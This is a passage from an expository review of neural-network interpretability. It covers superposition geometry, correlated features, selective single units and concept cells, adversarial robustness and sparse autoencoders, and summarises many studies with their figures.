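The switch from one arrangement to another is abrupt. The previous section's example had two on–off features and one unit. If each feature is active with probability p and the second has an importance I below 1, dropping the second feature gives an expected loss of pI. Representing the features in opposite directions gives an expected loss of p²(1 + I), because the network misses both whenever they occur together. Sharing the unit is therefore better when p is below I/(1 + I), which is 50% for equal importance and 9% if the second feature is a tenth as important. At that boundary, the best length for the second feature's direction jumps from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of jump in networks they trained.

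### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much of the layer a feature has to itself, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / the sum of (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)² over all features j, including i

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature that is orthogonal to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature has 0. If all directions have length 1, we can read the value off the Gram matrix by squaring the entries in the feature's row, adding them up and dividing 1 by the result. For three directions at 120 degrees this gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3.

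| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Sum of squares in each row | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 2.67 | 3/8 |

The dimensionalities of the features in each shape add up to the number of dimensions the shape occupies. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that the total cannot exceed the number of units, so a network that increases one feature's dimensionality has to reduce that of others.

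When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 units, the features' dimensionalities clustered at these fractions. Opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Some larger shapes were combinations of smaller ones at right angles. For instance, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle with an opposite pair perpendicular to it, and the two groups don't interfere with each other.

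Elhage and colleagues suspected that such tidy shapes were partly specific to their toy model. The shapes are also fragile. Making one of the pentagon's five features about 2.5 times rarer than the rest turned the other four into two opposite pairs and left the rare one without a direction. Shi and colleagues report that in a related model with a different error function, features tend to share one large block instead of splitting into small shapes.

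### When overlap carries signal

Real features are rarely independent, so Elhage and colleagues also tried groups of features that always appeared together. The networks gave the features in a group orthogonal directions if there was room. With less room, the networks placed these features side by side, and with still less they merged them into one direction. Features that never appeared together ended up opposite each other. Most of this fits the view that overlap acts as noise, which does the least harm between features that are never active together.

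Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real text from Wikipedia and got different results. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs.

Before the bias and the ReLU are applied, a word's own contribution to its readout is |wᵢ|² fᵢ, where fᵢ is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The rest is interference from other words. Suppose two words always occur together and the layer has one unit. If both have a weight of 0.71, the readout for the first word is 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂. This equals f₁ because f₁ = f₂, so half of the correct answer comes from interference.

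This generalises. A linear network of this kind does best by keeping the data's first m principal components, the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most. If the data vary along no more than m directions, the network reconstructs them exactly. Measuring each feature from its average, the interference on feature i is then

(1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ

which is precisely the part that the feature's own signal lacks. Word counts from real text vary along more directions than that, so some error remains. The ReLU and a negative bias can suppress part of it, for example when "December" suggests "Christmas" in a passage that doesn't mention Christmas.

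Using constructive interference also takes smaller weights than filtering interference out. A network that filters it out gives each stored feature a direction of length about 1, so storing all 10,000 words would take a total squared length of about 10,000. Keeping 1,000 principal components takes only 1,000. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights routinely used in training, therefore favours keeping the principal components, and so does a narrow layer. Prieto and colleagues showed the effect of width with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring. Networks with fewer than six units arranged the features in a circle, those with six to ten units arranged them in opposite pairs, and those with 12 units gave each feature its own orthogonal direction.

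The networks trained on text behaved similarly. With 200 units, the word directions formed clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters faded at 800 units and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 units, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. "December" therefore helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled out. Although no two months had orthogonal directions, a linear readout explained 98% of their variance.

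Rarer words depended on their context even more. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in real passages the reconstruction explained over half of the word's variance. Other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that mentioned the band. But because the layer infers the word partly from the words that usually appear with it, it would probably fail to reconstruct "Beatles" in an unusual context.

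Most words still needed the ReLU. In an 800-unit network, a linear readout could explain at least half the variance for the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout to reach that level. Even the helpful overlap was partly a way to save space. In wider layers, the months became nearly orthogonal, although they still occurred together just as often.

The toy models with correlated groups gave such different results because their features appeared together but varied independently in strength. The data therefore had no small set of main directions, and a network that merged two features lost the difference between them.

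A circle or a map can also appear without any correlation in the input. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, showing it each pair only once. The learned city vectors contained a map, and a linear readout explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted to. Keeping only the directions in the vectors that encoded the map reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. In the first section's terms, the overlap between nearby cities comes from composition. These cities have similar coordinates, which the task requires, so removing the overlap would not help the network do the task, even with a wider layer.

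### Axes of meaning in language models

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, but researchers can choose some properties and measure how much their directions overlap. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, chose 32 pairs of opposites, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. In an earlier survey, 1,750 people in the US had rated 360 words on the same scales, and each word received about 24 ratings per scale.

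Kozlowski and Boutyline represented each word by a model's average activations in one layer across four short prompts about that word. To get the direction of an axis, they averaged the differences between ten pairs of antonyms, such as "good" minus "bad" and "great" minus "terrible". They used two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. On every scale, the words' positions along the axis correlated with the human ratings, with coefficients between 0.3 and just over 0.8.

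The axes also overlapped in a human-like way. If people rated words similarly on two scales, the corresponding axes in the model tended to have a high cosine. With 32 orthogonal axes of equal length, each principal component would account for 3.1% of the variance, and any three for about 9%. The first three accounted for over 45% in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one. Psychologists have found since the 1950s that three dimensions (good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive) capture most of the variation in such ratings. The models' three components spanned a similar space, though only the good–bad dimension matched closely when the dimensions were compared individually.

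Crowding alone could not produce this overlap, because the smaller model's layer has 3,072 units, and random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But the "beautiful" and "good" axes may each combine a shared component of approval with a component specific to that axis, and these components could be orthogonal to each other, like colour and shape in Thorpe's semi-local code. The result therefore doesn't show that "beautiful" and "good" are single features with overlapping directions.

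Kozlowski and Boutyline then tested whether the overlap affects what the models do. They added one axis, scaled to a third of the activations' length, to the activations at a word, and asked the model which end of another scale it associated with the word. If the overlap matters, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" should also make the model more likely to call it soft. These side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. They were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the effect on the intended axis was also about ten times weaker, so the larger model's axes aren't necessarily more independent. Two pairs of models, from the Llama and Qwen3 families, gave similar results.

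Such side effects are a nuisance for anyone who wants to change one property and leave the rest alone, but they aren't necessarily errors, since people also tend to link the properties. It's unclear how much of the effect comes from the overlap between the directions. If later layers had learned that beautiful things tend to be soft, steering towards "beautiful" would have the same side effect even if the two directions were orthogonal.

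### Predicting which concepts a model fails to combine

Overlap could be more harmful when a model has to use two concepts together while still distinguishing them. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the angles between concepts predict failures on combinations the model hasn't yet seen. For each direction in a combination, the method adds up the absolute values of its cosines with the other directions and divides by the total number of directions. The combination's score is the highest of these results. For two concepts with one direction each, the score is half the absolute value of their cosine.

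Lu and colleagues first trained small Transformers on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump left twice" that the network has to translate into actions. They varied the width of the network and the share of possible commands in the training data. Here are the results for networks that saw only 4% of the commands:

| Width | New commands correct | Correlation between score and correctness |
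|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | −0.07 |
| 12 | 70% | −0.28 |
| 32 | 79% | −0.18 |
| 64 | 79% | −0.22 |

Commands with more overlap failed more often at every width, and differences in command length or in how often the words had occurred together did not explain this. Still, a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variance in correctness, so the overlap score is better at identifying groups of commands that are more likely to fail than at predicting individual errors.

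The language-model tests used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer each step separately, and took the two directions from its activations on the separate steps. They then sorted the questions into bins by score. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between score and accuracy across bins was −0.855. Averaging within bins removes much of the scatter, so we can't compare this figure with those in the table. Two larger models, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, showed a similarly strong pattern.

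The score also helped predict which facts a model would fail to recall in another language, based on the overlap between the fact's English representation and the main directions of text in that language. In Llama-3.2-3B, for every language tested, it beat a baseline that used only the overall failure rate. Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B was an exception, perhaps because bilingual training lets that model represent facts directly in Chinese.

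Some overlap was more informative than the rest. The raw activations formed large clusters by type of prompt, and these clusters largely determined the angles. Lu and colleagues' predictions improved when they subtracted each cluster's average before computing the score. This makes sense if later layers can ignore a component that all the directions share, as they can in Garg and colleagues' construction from the previous section.

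These experiments measured angles without changing them, so they don't establish that overlap caused the errors. The model might not have learned to distinguish two concepts well, which could cause both the overlap and the errors. Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the test questions to choose which layer to measure, so the method needs some answers to combined questions before it can predict the rest.

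SCAN shows why it is hard to sort overlaps into useful similarity and crowding. In networks that had seen few commands, the action words clustered together, and so did the words that modify them. "Run" and "jump" play the same role in a command, so there is good reason for them to overlap, but the network must still output different actions for them. As with chimpanzees and gorillas, the right amount of overlap depends on what the network has to predict. By that standard, the map of cities is the clearest case of useful similarity, and the months and meaning axes also look useful because their overlaps follow real associations. Opposite pairs of independent features in the toy models are clearly crowding. For the two-step questions, crowding is more likely because the model has to keep the steps separate, but only an experiment that changed the angles could confirm this.

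### Model size and adversarial attacks

Crowding might also help explain why wider models make better predictions. The average squared overlap between random directions is 1/m, where m is the number of units. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a network stores many more features than it has units, its error should therefore fall as 1/m. Shi and colleagues report that Liu's group found this in toy models and fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 to openly available language models. At that exponent, doubling the width would cut the part of the error that depends on width by 47%, compared with 50% at an exponent of 1.

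The match is suggestive, but the analysis treated each token as one feature and examined only the final layer of weights, which turns activations into predictions. Even in the toy model, the exponent changes if some features are much more common than others. A stronger test would be to change the overlaps while keeping the width fixed, and check whether the error changes as predicted.

The evidence on adversarial attacks is more direct, at least in small networks. These attacks are small changes to an input that cause large errors. If directions have length 1, and we ignore the bias and the ReLU, the most damaging change of length η shifts the squared readout error of feature i by

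η² / Dᵢ

where Dᵢ is the feature's dimensionality. An attack can therefore do twice as much damage to a feature in an opposite pair as to one with its own dimension, and 2.5 times as much in a pentagon. It does this by slightly changing many other features whose overlaps all push the readout the same way, which rarely happens by chance. When Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with changes a tenth as long as the average input, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. It closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

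Stevinson and colleagues tested the explanation further in 2026 with small classifiers, as Shi and colleagues describe. The attacks found by following the gradient closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. When correlations in the data led separately trained networks to the same arrangement, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned orthogonal directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

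Training networks on adversarial inputs can make them more robust, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that it also reduces superposition in toy models. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reports that, with 100 features and 20 units, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones did. The directions of the features they kept were also closer to forming opposite pairs. With 30 strong and 70 weak features, the adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones.

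Elimadi attributes this partly to the harmful overlaps of the weak features, but the features' small size may be enough to explain it. They were 30 times weaker than the strong features, so dropping one added only 1/900 as much squared error as dropping a strong one. At 80% sparsity, the attacks had a length of about 1.3, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so a network could hardly have protected the weak features, whatever their directions.

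Results from larger networks conflict. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in more robust versions of an image classifier, while Bereska and colleagues found in 2025 that the effective number of features can rise as a network becomes more robust, particularly on simple tasks that leave the network spare capacity. Both groups had to estimate the features indirectly and used different measures, so they may not have been counting the same thing.

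## When single units come to stand for single things

Rotating all the feature directions in a layer together leaves every overlap between them unchanged. The Gram matrix, which contains only these overlaps, therefore can't show whether single units stand for single things, because that depends on how the directions line up with the layer's axes. In some layers, nothing in training favors aligning the directions with the axes.

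As the first section explained, a next layer that computes only weighted sums can undo such a rotation in its weights. (For activations h, weights V and a rotation R, VRᵀRh = Vh.) *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, extends this argument to the residual stream of a Transformer, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. If the matrices that write to the stream apply a rotation and those that read from it undo the rotation, the model's output stays the same for every text. The normalisation steps in between divide the vector by its root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length, so the rotation doesn't affect it. The next weights can absorb any scaling of individual units. After the rotation, each unit of the stream holds a mixture of what several units held before, so there is no reason to expect any of them to be meaningful by itself.

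### What makes the axes special

Any operation that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry. For example, ReLU leaves the one-hot patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged. If we first rotate them by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), ReLU changes the second to (0, 0.71), which has an overlap of 0.5 with the first.

The effect is visible in language models. Besides attention, each Transformer layer contains a block that applies an activation function to thousands of units and adds a weighted sum of the results to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) looked for the smallest part of Llama 3.1 8B that could choose the right verb form after phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars". They tested each candidate set by holding everything outside it at its average activation. Sets of units taken just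 after the activation function were about 100 times smaller than sets of entries in the block's output vector. With a better method of ranking units, about 200 were enough for near-perfect performance.

A penalty on the sum of the absolute activations also favours patterns with a single active unit, because this sum is 1 for the pattern (1, 0) but about 1.4 for (0.71, 0.71). A penalty on the sum of the squares doesn't have this effect, because that sum is 1 for both patterns.

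Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, makes it risky to rely on one unit. If n equally active units carry the same feature and each drops out with probability p, the variance of the rescaled readout is

p / (n(1 − p))

relative to the squared signal. At a dropout rate of 50%, this is 1 for a single unit and 0.1 for ten. Dropout therefore encourages a network to spread each feature over several units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists this as a possible cause of polysemantic units, since units that carry copies of many features have to share. If the layer has units to spare, however, each feature can have several units to itself. Equal and independent Gaussian noise on every unit doesn't favour any axes, because its distribution is the same in every direction.

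Even the training algorithm can make the axes matter. Ordinary gradient descent follows the same path however the axes are rotated. Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models, can follow a different path because it rescales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount, so a gradient of (1, 0.1) produces a step along (1, 1). If the axes were rotated so that one lay along the gradient, the step would lie exactly along the gradient too.

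*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested this in attention, where only the product of two weight matrices determines how strongly one word attends to another. Rotating both matrices together leaves the product unchanged. Singh trained copies of a Transformer that differed only by such rotations. With gradient descent the copies stayed indistinguishable, but with Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56%. The choice of axes therefore affects what a network learns with Adam, but the experiment doesn't show that the units along those axes become meaningful.

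### Sharing a unit by accident

Even when the axes are special, one unit can represent several unrelated features. The usual explanation is that the layer has more features than units. Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can also happen when there are more than enough units for each feature to have its own.

Their network resembles the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with a penalty on the sum of absolute activations. Each training input contains only one feature, and each feature starts with small random weights to all m units. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its current size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from all of them. The smaller weights disappear and the largest remains, so the random starting weights largely determine which unit represents the feature.

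Two features have a chance of 1 in m of starting with their largest weights on the same unit. If these weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and one of them loses the unit. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the unit's activation positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output then hides the overlap, and nothing pushes the features apart. Since n features form about n²/2 pairs, the expected number of shared units is about

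n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared units in a layer of 256 units and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Simulations over this range agreed with it. The number would fall below one only in a layer of more than 16,000 units.

The result depends on features never occurring together. If two features with opposite weights on a unit were often active together, they would cancel out, and the resulting errors would push training toward separating them. Unrelated features in real data rarely coincide, but nobody has measured how many polysemantic units in large networks arose this way.

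*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that initialising the units with a negative bias also produced more units that responded to a single feature. The share of such units was highest when the layer had one unit per feature.

A polysemantic unit is therefore weak evidence that a layer has too few dimensions for its features. It doesn't even prove that the features' directions overlap, because the units of a rotated code are polysemantic too. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by directions rather than units.

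### Does a selective unit hold the knowledge?

Psychologists disagreed about single units long before researchers could inspect language models. Mike Page in 2000 and Jeffrey Bowers in 2009 defended localist models, in which every familiar word, face or object has its own unit. Such a unit may also respond to other things. In McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading, for example, each word has one unit, and the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue". Bowers argued that what matters is what a unit codes for, not how many things activate it. He cited highly selective brain cells as evidence for localist models.

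Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, reply that this argument confuses activity with knowledge. A network's knowledge is in its weights. In the reading model, only the weights of one unit record that the letters t-i-m-e form a word, so removing that unit removes the model's knowledge of the word. But finding a unit that responds only to "time" wouldn't show that it alone holds this knowledge, because the weights of many other units might also hold some.

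Plaut and McClelland also doubt that anyone can say what "one thing" is. A person can recognise a piece of toast they have never seen before, so there can't already be a unit for that piece. A unit for toast in general would lose distinctions that sometimes matter, such as the kind of bread or what is on it. If every remembered piece had its own unit, recognising a new one would depend on many units together, which Plaut and McClelland count as a distributed representation. Page's definition avoids part of this problem because it requires dedicated units only for familiar items, but someone still has to decide what counts as an item.

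Page showed, however, that a common argument for distributed codes is also unreliable. In 1996, Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed recordings from 14 cells in the visual cortex of monkeys. The number of faces that could be told apart from the cells' responses grew exponentially with the number of cells, which they took as a sign of a distributed code. Page built a network with one unit for each of 110 face images, in which a unit responded more strongly the closer the input was to its face. When Page analysed the responses of up to 14 units, always leaving out the unit for the face on display, the number of distinguishable faces again grew exponentially. Each unit contributed between 0.23 and 0.4 bits, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 bits for each monkey cell.

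Each unit in Page's network stands for a different face, but the activation patterns for different faces overlap heavily, so the code is localist by Page's definition and distributed by Blank's.

### Three different tests

The two sides rely on different evidence. Bowers and Page look mainly at selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to one thing than to others. Plaut and McClelland's argument about knowledge requires a removal test, in which the experimenter sets a unit to zero and checks what the network can no longer do. A third test is for decodability, or whether a readout can recover the thing from the layer's activations.

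These tests can give different answers even for two entities, A and B:

| Layer | What a unit responds to | Can a weighted sum recover A? | Effect of removing one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | A only, or B only | Yes | One entity is lost |
| Two units for each entity | A only, or B only | Yes | Little, if the readout can use the other copy |
| Code rotated by 45 degrees | Both | Yes | The readouts for A and B become identical |
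| One-hot code with no outgoing weights | A only, or B only | Yes | None |

In the third row, if A has strength a and B has strength b, removing the first unit leaves both readouts at 0.5a + 0.5b, so the unit matters a great deal even though it isn't selective. In the last row, the units are perfectly selective, but the network doesn't use them.

### When selective units appear

In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained small networks to sort 500 patterns into ten classes. All patterns in a class shared a block of active input units, and the rest of each pattern was random. Gale and colleagues measured selectivity much as in the earlier word-list experiments, but with a threshold of only 0.05. They also counted units that were always less active for one class than for the rest. They could present every pattern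 to the network, which is impossible with a brain.

Usually no more than 10% of the hidden units were selective. With dropout during training, their number changed as follows:

| Dropout rate | Average number of selective units | Range across networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 73.8 | 0–125 |

At the usual rates of 20% to 50%, dropout made little difference. At 90%, there were about seven selective units per class on average. This fits the variance formula above, since several dedicated units can represent the same class without mixing it with others.

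The networks in the table produced a pattern over 50 output units for each class. When the output was one-hot instead, far fewer hidden units became selective, perhaps because the output layer already provided a dedicated unit for each class. Selective units also depended on what the members of a class had in common, and they disappeared when Gale and colleagues randomly switched off about 40% of the shared block in each pattern.

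In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) found little support for the idea that networks need dedicated units to learn arbitrary mappings, in which similar inputs can need unrelated outputs. Such units might be expected because separating the hidden patterns reduces interference. Vankov and Bowers trained networks on up to 1,000 random pairs of binary patterns, in 36 combinations of input density, layer size and number of pairs. None of the networks developed a selective unit, even with a threshold of 0.3. Assigning ten similar patterns to each output made no difference.

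Vankov and Bowers did find some selective units when they used photographs of faces. When the network had to give the same output for all ten photographs of a person, about six of its 500 hidden units became selective for particular people. When each photograph had its own output, no units did. They had no good explanation for the contrast with the binary patterns. The lack of selective units is less surprising, because linearly independent patterns are enough for an arbitrary mapping. The stricter threshold may also explain part of the difference from Gale and colleagues' results.

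### Removing units from image networks

Larger networks often contain selective units. *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (Bowers, 2017) argues that these units support localist theories. Part of the evidence comes from activation maximisation, which generates an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Bowers takes a recognisable object in the image as a sign of localist coding. But the method finds only what activates a unit most, so it can miss other things that activate it strongly. It also doesn't show whether the network needs the unit.

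Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by removing units one at a time. They measured selectivity as

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is a unit's average activation for the class it responds to most and μ₂ its average for all other classes. In networks that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from removal was only 0.095. In networks that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Batch normalisation, a common method of rescaling activations during training, made units less selective but increased the information they carried about the classes.

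These results are averaged over all classes, which can hide a selective unit's importance to particular classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, looked at each class separately. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50 points. Even a loss of 50 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by less than 0.14 points.

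For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points. Removing more selective units tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class. These drops are somewhat exaggerated because each is the largest among 365 classes, and each class had only 200 test images. But chance is unlikely to explain the largest drops, especially since the affected classes matched the images that activated the unit.

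A class still depended on several units. Removing the five that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. The bed unit also helped the network recognize several kinds of place, so it stood for a feature those classes shared rather than for one class.

### Single units in language models

Selectivity is harder to establish in language models because the range of possible inputs is large. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2 units with the highest activations for each of two classes of film review, and found that the two sets shared more than 60% of their units. Two random sets of that size would share about 30%, but units that are highly active for most texts would appear in both sets without representing either class.

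The opposite mistake is to call a unit selective because the test left out the other things it responds to. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven languages and found that 93.3% of the units associated with Chinese also served one or two other languages. The largest group, 57.6% of the total, served Chinese and Japanese. Without Japanese in the comparison, many of these units could have looked specific to Chinese.

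Deciding what counts as a single thing is again a problem. A unit that is active for both river banks and savings banks seems polysemantic if we count meanings, but it may just respond to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that common measures of polysemanticity overlook such shared word forms.

Removal tests help, but the results depend on how researchers choose the units. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes how Le and Li intervened on units that earlier work had labelled language-specific based on when they were active. These units scored near zero on a measure of language-specific effects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) instead chose units by their estimated effect on the model's answers. In six models, removing the units for language tasks caused grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact, while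 removing those for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

In November 2026, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, published a search for small groups of units that work together. They recorded which units most influenced the next word in ten million prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, and grouped those that repeatedly appeared together. One group has six units, each in a different layer, which make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an":

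| Change to the six layers | Average change in the probability of the model's original first choice |
|---|---|
| Remove the six units | 0.42 |
| Remove all units except four that are active in most contexts | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six units and those four | 0.08 |

The original probability averaged 0.57. The six layers contain 86,016 such units, so a tiny fraction of them accounted for nearly all of the layers' effect. The group is also highly selective. In other data, a slightly larger version of the group was both necessary and sufficient for 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of those prompts ended in the article "an".

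But removing any one of the six units did almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the remaining units can make up for the missing one. If they had removed only one unit at a time, they could have concluded that none mattered. The knowledge is confined to a few units but doesn't depend on any one of them, so the result doesn't fully support either side of the older dispute.

Such groups explain only part of what the model does. Groups of up to 128 units accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. The search could have missed some groups, and other computations may involve too many units for this method to find.

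### Concept cells and grandmother cells

The best-known version of the idea that one cell stands for one thing began as a joke. According to *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019), the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969 about a fictional surgeon who removes the brain cells that encode a patient's mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but loses every association with his own. The surgeon then moves on to "grandmother cells". The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed a similar idea around the same time, which he called "gnostic units".

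In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from cells in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, that responded to particular people. One cell responded to photographs of Jennifer Aniston, and another to photographs of Halle Berry and to her written name. Researchers now call these concept cells. The first cell also seems to have responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, and Quian Quiroga's group warned against concluding that any of the cells stood for only one person.

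A small sample of images can make a cell look far more selective than it is. Plaut and McClelland cite a later estimate from the same group that each familiar thing activates about 2 in every 1,000 cells in this region, or about 2 million cells. A typical cell then responds to about 2 in every 1,000 familiar things, or 50 to 150 in total by the group's estimate. Suppose we test such cells with pictures of 100 different things. About 82% of the cells won't respond at all, and of those that do, 90% will respond to exactly one. To have a 90% chance of finding a second thing that activates a given cell, we would need to try about 1,150 more.

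Recording from a few cells can't rule out dedicated cells either. If each familiar face has its own cell, the few recorded will probably not include those for the faces in the experiment, as in Page's simulation. Page finds a 1994 study more convincing, in which Sakai, Naya and Miyashita found cells in monkeys that responded strongly to patterns the monkeys had learned, and less as the patterns changed in either direction. This suggests that the cells' responses were centred on the learned patterns, as Page's definition requires, but not that each cell represented only those patterns.

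Barwich argues that neuroscientists never properly tested the grandmother-cell hypothesis because they never settled what it meant. They left open whether the cell should respond to one particular grandmother or to grandmothers in general, and whether the smell of her house should activate it as well as her face. Most researchers eventually lost interest in the hypothesis without disproving it.

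## Recoding distributed activations so that people can read them

To understand or adjust a layer, a person needs to name its features, detect them, and change one without changing the others. Labeling single units fails even when the features' directions don't overlap, as the rotated code shows, because each feature is represented by a direction rather than by a single unit. Once we know the directions, overlap need not prevent us from detecting the features, because we can use dual readout vectors, as in the linear associator. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), these were (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25).

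Changing a feature is harder, because the outcome depends on the readout vectors that later layers use. If we add δ times the direction aᵢ to the activations, a later readout of feature j changes by

δ (bⱼ·aᵢ)

Suppose we add (1, 0) to raise the first feature by 1. The next layer's reading of the second feature stays the same if it uses (0, 1.25), but rises by 0.6 if it uses the second feature's own direction, (0.6, 0.8). In that case, we could instead add (1, −0.75), which is orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8) and so leaves the reading unchanged. We can therefore detect overlapping features and change one without affecting the other, as long as we know the relevant vectors and the layer has enough dimensions to separate the features. In a language model, we usually have to find the vectors first.

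### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to find a layer's feature directions without being told what the features are. It works as follows:

1. We record the layer's activations x for many texts.
2. An encoder multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and applies ReLU. This gives the activations z of a much wider layer. Some versions keep only the K largest entries of z and set the rest to zero.
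3. A decoder multiplies a learned direction dᵢ by each activation zᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant. The sum x̂ is a reconstruction of x.
4. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss

|x − x̂|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second favours using few units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a wide layer of 73,728 units for the 2,304 activations in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model.

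The earlier ReLU readout of three directions in a plane shows the intended result. When only one feature is active at a time, the readout turns overlapping patterns on two units into a one-hot code on three units. The language model itself still uses the overlapping patterns.

Each autoencoder unit has two vectors, a readout vector in the encoder and a direction in the decoder. The two coincide if the features are orthogonal but must differ if the features overlap. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between them, with higher similarity for features that overlapped less with others.

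Early autoencoders trained on the activations of small Transformers had units for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers later trained autoencoders on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong features

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found the right features. *A is for Absorption* (2024) illustrates this problem using words that start with S. Suppose the feature "starts with S" has the direction s and the word "short" has an additional direction w, where s and w are orthogonal and have length 1. The word "short" then produces the activations s + w. An autoencoder with one unit for each feature activates both units at strength 1, so the second term of the loss is 2λ.

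It can lower the second term to 1.41λ by turning the second unit's direction to (s + w)/√2, which lets that unit reconstruct "short" on its own with an activation of 1.41. The first unit must then be inactive for "short", so its readout vector becomes s − w, and it still responds to "sun" but not to "short". The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the more specific unit has absorbed part of the general feature. The two learned directions also have a cosine of 0.71, although the true ones are orthogonal.

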